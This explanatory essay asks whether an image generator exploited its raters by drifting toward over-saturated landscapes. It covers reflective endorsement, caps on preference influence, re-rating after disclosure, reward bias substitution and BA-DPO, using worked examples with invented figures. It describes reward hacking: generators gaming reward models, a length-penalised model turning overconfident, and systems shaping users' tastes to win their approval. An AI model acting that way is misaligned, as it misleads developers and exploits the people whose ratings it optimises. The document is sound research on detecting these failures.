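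The gains are hard to interpret because participants labelled the test examples after the dialogue. Several said in interviews that the examples and suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Blair and colleagues tested both versions on these labels, but only the reflective version had a record of the conversation in which people changed their minds. Some of its advantage may therefore come from predicting opinions that the dialogue helped create. Collecting labels before the conversation as well would show how much of the advantage comes from this.

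Kanwal and Tran offer a formal definition of reflective endorsement that covers a whole course of change. They write τ for everything that happens between a person and a system up to time T, and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end. The system is acceptable only if:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

D measures how dissatisfied the person is when she looks back on τ with the preferences she has at time T. It is high if she would rather have had some readily available alternative, such as the same landscapes with less colour. The tolerance ε sets how much regret is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure D, and a rater's endorsement after disclosure is one possible measure. They also note that the result depends on T, so a person could approve of τ after a month and regret it after a year.

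A generator judged by a person's final preferences could pass by slowly teaching her to love saturation, because by time T she would like the result. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a separate limit on influence. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, and cap both the gap at each moment and the sum of the gaps over time.

Suppose a rater's weight on saturation would have stayed at 0.60 with a generator whose colours never changed. With the drifting generator, it rises to 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00 over four months. The monthly gaps from 0.60 are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, which add up to 1.00. If the cap on the total is 0.80, the generator has exceeded it, even if she strongly endorses the result.

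A developer can randomly assign people to one generator or the other and compare the groups, since nobody can observe the same rater with both. If people who used the drifting generator endorse saturation much more often than people who used the stable one, the drift helped produce the approval that the developer would cite to defend it.

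## Deciding whether a system exploited its raters

To conclude that the generator exploited its raters through saturation, an analyst has to show that training made the landscapes more saturated, that the extra saturation raised their scores, and that the raters don't stand by the increase. Comparing the generator with its untrained version tests the first claim, and comparing scores for edited copies of the same landscape tests the second, so only the third requires disclosure and re-rating.

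*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in image generation as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. By this definition, the landscapes count as reward hacking only if the raters' informed judgment disagrees with their first one.

The disagreement can be partial, so an estimate of its size is more useful to a developer than a yes or no. Suppose training raised saturation by two standard deviations. In the worked example, the weight on saturation was 0.60, so the extra colour added 1.2 points. The true disclosure lowered the weight by 0.26, so informed raters removed 0.52 of those points. If we also subtract the effect of the false disclosure, the figure is 0.32. Raters therefore withdrew between 27% and 43% of the points that the extra saturation had added.

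### The four outcomes

A rater can endorse or disown saturation, and she can revise her ratings or leave them alone.

| Outcome | Explanations still open | Most useful further check | Support for exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disowns and revises | She never valued saturation; she complied; the disclosure gave her a new taste; she is ashamed of a taste she still has | Are people who never heard the disclosure happier with a vivid picture after a month? | Moderate; strong if they are not |
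| Disowns but doesn't revise | She tried to correct her scores and failed; she wanted to look consistent; she gave the answer that sounded right | Does she prefer her ranking of the landscapes when all have the same saturation? | Weak; strong if she does |
| Endorses but revises | She accepts some saturation but had rewarded it too much; she complied; she now notices the colour and tires of it | How much saturation does she accept? | Weak for moderate saturation; possibly strong for more |
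| Endorses and doesn't revise | She likes strong colour; she is justifying her old scores; the generator shaped her taste | Do people who used a generator with stable colours endorse saturation as often? | Very weak; evidence against it if they do |

The table works better for groups than for individuals. If a rater scores 160 new landscapes in each round, the change in her weight has a standard error of about √(0.16² + 0.16²) = 0.23. Her weight would have to change by about 0.44, more than the average revision in the worked example, before we could be fairly confident that she had revised it at all.

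### Disowning a taste one really has

People sometimes disown things they love. Togans and McConnell (2025) study guilty pleasures as an everyday case of ambivalence, and a picture of a lurid sunset could easily be a guilty pleasure. A rater may enjoy it, believe that a person of taste wouldn't, and tell the researcher that the colour should not have counted. It seems odd to say that the generator exploited her by giving her a picture she enjoys.

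In *An empirical investigation of guilty pleasures*, Goffin and Cova (2019) ran three studies on the norms behind the guilt people feel about some things they enjoy. They tentatively conclude that this guilt has more to do with personal norms and social expectations than with aesthetic norms. They also point to earlier findings that most people deny there are any aesthetic norms. So when an analyst asks whether saturation is an acceptable reason for a high score, some raters may be thinking about what sort of person they want to be, or what other people would say, rather than the quality of the picture.

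The best reply is that it also matters what sort of person she wants to be. If a rater sincerely wishes colour moved her less, she is like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and a company that profits from a liking she rejects isn't serving her well, however much she enjoys the pictures. But a rater who is merely embarrassed by her taste, and would happily look at lurid sunsets as long as nobody knew, has no complaint against the generator.

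A rater who disowns her preference for vivid pictures may object to it herself or may only worry about what others would think. To find out which, the analyst can ask which pictures she would want if nobody else would ever see them, and then whether she would change what she likes if she could. Disowning the preference supports a verdict of exploitation only if the objection is her own, and the case is stronger if she also gets little lasting enjoyment from the vivid pictures. If she does enjoy them, the generator has played on a weakness but hasn't misled her about what she would like, and letting her turn the colour down may be all she needs.

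### Endorsing a taste the system created

Endorsement has the opposite problem. Kanwal and Tran argue that when a system satisfies people's expressed preferences, we still can't tell whether it respects their agency or achieves its goals by shaping what they want.

One answer is that outside influences shape every taste. Kanwal and Tran themselves consider influence on preferences unavoidable and not bad in itself, and they note that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences deliberately. If any influence from the generator invalidated an endorsement, no regular user's approval could count.

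Kanwal and Tran describe a similar problem with a rule from Carroll and colleagues, who study systems that can change people's preferences. The rule accepts a course of action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might have. Doing nothing always meets this condition, so Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often recommend doing nothing.

A more workable approach is to give more weight to endorsements that the generator had less chance to influence. The analyst can recruit raters who have never used it. They will have seen plenty of vivid pictures elsewhere, but this generator didn't shape their taste, so their endorsement is good evidence against exploitation. Once regular users have re-rated, the analyst can also tell them why the generator's landscapes became more vivid. If someone then withdraws her endorsement, it depended on not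 knowing how she came by the taste. Even if she keeps it, she is judging the generator's influence with the taste it may have given her, so endorsement by regular users is weak evidence unless a randomised comparison supports it.

### How much saturation is acceptable

A rater who endorses saturation probably doesn't endorse every amount of it. In *Aesthetics Without Semantics*, the more colourful unaltered images got higher ratings. But people who edited images to make them uglier drained the colour from some and exaggerated it in others, and including the edited images reversed the correlation.

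For *Human vs Objective Evaluation of Colourisation Performance*, Mullery and Whelan (2022) made 65 recoloured versions of each of 20 photographs and collected 1,260 usable surveys. Slightly stronger colour raised the scores, but larger increases and any decrease lowered them. Participants judged how natural the colours looked rather than how much they liked them, but studies of liking suggest a similar pattern. *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* describes a study in which people preferred slightly more colourful images to the originals, and notes that Western adults generally prefer saturated colours if they are not "too vivid".

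A single driver weight can't represent a preference that rises and then falls. It describes only the range of saturation that raters saw. So the test should include landscapes at the generator's original level of saturation, its current level, and the level that further training would probably produce. The following scores are invented, and the second set is adjusted for the change among raters who heard no disclosure:

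| Level | Saturation above the original, in standard deviations | Average score before disclosure | Average score after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Current | 2 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Projected | 4 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

Informed raters still prefer the current landscapes to the original ones, but by 0.7 points instead of 1.2, so the first ratings exaggerated a real improvement. Between the current level of saturation and the projected one, uninformed scores rise by 0.4 points and informed scores fall by 0.9. If the developer keeps training with uninformed ratings, the generator will earn higher scores for pictures that informed raters like less. The developer should therefore stop adding saturation, but doesn't need to remove what has already been added. A test that used only the current landscapes would have missed the fall in informed scores.

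If the uninformed score had also fallen at the projected level, that would mean the raters already disliked such pictures. A generator that kept making them would then be exploiting the reward model rather than the raters, and fresh ratings would be enough to show this.

Reward models can certainly push a generator past what people like. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, examined a common training method that makes a group of images from one prompt, scores them, and calculates:

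advantage = (image's score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Images from the same prompt often get nearly identical scores. If their standard deviation is 0.001, an image only 0.002 above the average has an advantage of 2, and training pushes towards it as hard as if it were far better than the rest. A tiny bias in the reward model can therefore have a large effect. Training on HPSv2 again led to over-saturated images, while training on another reward model, UnifiedReward, made them unnaturally dark. Replacing each image's score with the share of pairwise comparisons it wins reduced the problem.

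To project the saturation level, the analyst should train a copy of the generator for longer and look at the images it makes. Extrapolating from the past trend is less reliable because the direction of drift depends on the reward model. The new images will differ in more than colour, so raters should also see edited copies that differ only in saturation.

Raters should score each picture on its own. Laeng, Øvervoll and Ala-Pettersen (2025), in *Original art paintings are chosen over their “color-rotated” versions*, found that people liked paintings and hue-shifted copies about equally when they saw them one at a time, but picked the originals when they had to choose between them. Shifting the hues had reduced the contrast between colours, and in further experiments people chose whichever version had more colour contrast, whether or not it was the original. Eye tracking showed that the higher-contrast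 images captured attention.

So a picture can win a comparison partly because it catches the eye. This is a reason to be cautious about using the choice between vivid and muted copies to test endorsement. For the same reason, side-by-side votes, which developers often use to train reward models, may favour eye-catching pictures from the start.

### When raters disagree

Suppose 60% of raters endorse saturation and 40% disown it. An average informed weight of 0.34 could then come from endorsers with a weight of about 0.55 and disowners with a weight of about 0.03, with nobody near 0.34. In this case the generator satisfied one group and exploited the other, and the analyst should report the two groups separately, with their sizes. With 100 raters, the 95% interval for the share of endorsers would run from about 50% to 70%, so it would be slightly uncertain which group is the majority.

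Pooling raters' votes can hide differences in their biases. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) simulated 60 annotators who voted between chatbot answers signed with different first names. Two groups of 20 tended to favour one set of names, and a third group of 20 leaned the other way. When two answers differed only in the name, the votes partly cancelled, and the favoured names won about 67% of the time, although the annotators' average bias would have implied about 76%. A single bias estimated for everyone predicted the third group's votes no better than chance.

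A developer who has to ship one generator may still want to follow the majority. This is easy to explain, but it ignores how much each side cares. Suppose that if the colours were muted, each endorser would lose 0.3 points and each disowner would gain 1 point. With 60 endorsers and 40 disowners, the endorsers would lose 18 points in total and the disowners would gain 40, yet the majority would choose vivid colours. Adding up points assumes that one person's point is worth the same as another's, which is debatable, but a count of votes can't capture strength of feeling at all.

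Training a separate model for each group avoids the compromise, but it takes more computation and depends on sorting people correctly. Ferrara and colleagues tested a method meant to discover the groups from the votes and train a model for each. It put 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators into one group and took five times as many training steps as any other method they compared. The re-rating test makes sorting easier because raters say directly whether they endorse the driver, though some would answer differently if asked again.

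A saturation setting would do most of what separate models could do, and it would take almost no resources. The developer could use the majority's preference as the default and let everyone else change it. Separate models make more sense for drivers that users can't easily describe or adjust, such as the rhythm of a story's sentences.

### Removing a driver can strengthen another

If raters disown saturation, the obvious remedy is to penalise it during training. But the generator will still be looking for ways to raise its score, and it may turn to contrast or glowing light instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. It is what happened in their experiment with a length penalty, where they trained a small language model on this score:

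adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The researchers ran the training four times at each of three penalty sizes (λ = 0, 4 and 8). As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes), and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

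The model's confidence also became less informative. The probability that it was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems, so the penalty was responsible. It probably had this effect because shorter answers leave less room for hedging, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident. A measure of sycophancy showed no significant change.

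A developer could easily miss such a failure. Lamparth and colleagues used five reward models to re-test a published method for removing length bias. After the correction, four of the five models favoured shorter answers among answers to the same prompt. Yet across all prompts together, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, which looks like a near-complete success.

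They also proved that no measure calculated on a fixed set of evaluation data can reliably distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the data include the true quality of every answer. This is because such data don't show what the system will produce after training on the corrected reward. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a correction had succeeded without moving the bias elsewhere.

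A developer who penalises saturation has to retrain the generator and measure several other features of the new landscapes. Lamparth and colleagues would also want to know whether true quality improved. There is no measure of true quality for landscapes, but informed ratings can stand in for one. If contrast has risen, the analyst can disclose that to raters and run the test again.

### Separating the bias from the reward

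BA-DPO, the method that Ferrara and colleagues propose, tries to stop the bias from entering the model in the first place. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's votes without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO treats each vote as unbiased evidence of quality. BA-DPO instead assumes that annotator k responds to:

perceived score of A = r(A) + θₖ × g(A)

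Here r(A) is the quality of answer A, and g(A) is 1 if the answer has a certain attribute, such as being long, and 0 otherwise. The number θₖ is annotator k's bias towards that attribute. Training estimates r and θₖ together, but only r shapes the model's answers. When an annotator with a strong bias towards long answers votes for a long one, the model learns less from that vote, because the bias already explains part of it.

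In the experiment with signed answers, ordinary DPO raised the probability of a favoured kind of name from about 0.5 to between 0.96 and 0.99. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift. With real annotators, DPO lengthened a small model's answers by 96 tokens and a larger model's by 68, and BA-DPO removed about half of each increase. A rival method that penalises length led to another case of substitution. At its published strength, it cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with formatting to 70%, higher than under ordinary DPO.

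BA-DPO requires someone to declare which attribute counts as a bias, because this can't be determined from the votes. Suppose every rater favours vivid landscapes. Adding 0.5 to the quality of every vivid landscape and subtracting 0.5 from every rater's bias toward them would leave the probability of every vote unchanged, so the votes are equally consistent with vividness being a real merit or a shared bias. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice normative. In their experiments, the trained model mostly keeps the attribute about as common as it was before training, though a developer can set a different target.

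The re-rating test could help developers decide whether to declare saturation at all, based on raters' endorsements and disownings, and what level to target, based on scores at different levels. In the invented example, returning to the original saturation would lose 0.7 points that informed raters had kept, so a target near the current level would be better. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that developers could estimate the right level from a few annotators known to be unbiased. Nobody can identify such people when it comes to taste, but raters who have heard a disclosure and had a chance to reconsider may be the nearest substitute. This is speculative, since the experiments used only text.

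Neither method deals with a driver that nobody has thought to measure. If the generator has also learnt to put a red boat on every lake, raters can give a clear verdict on saturation without anyone finding out about the boats. Ferrara and colleagues found that when they declared only one of two biased attributes, the other stayed in the model. An analyst can still look for signs of an unmeasured driver. If training raised the average rating by 1.5 points and saturation accounts for 1.2, the other 0.3 came from something else. Raters could compare old and new landscapes with the saturation equalised and say what else has changed. But even if the measured drivers explain the whole increase, two unmeasured ones may be cancelling each other out.
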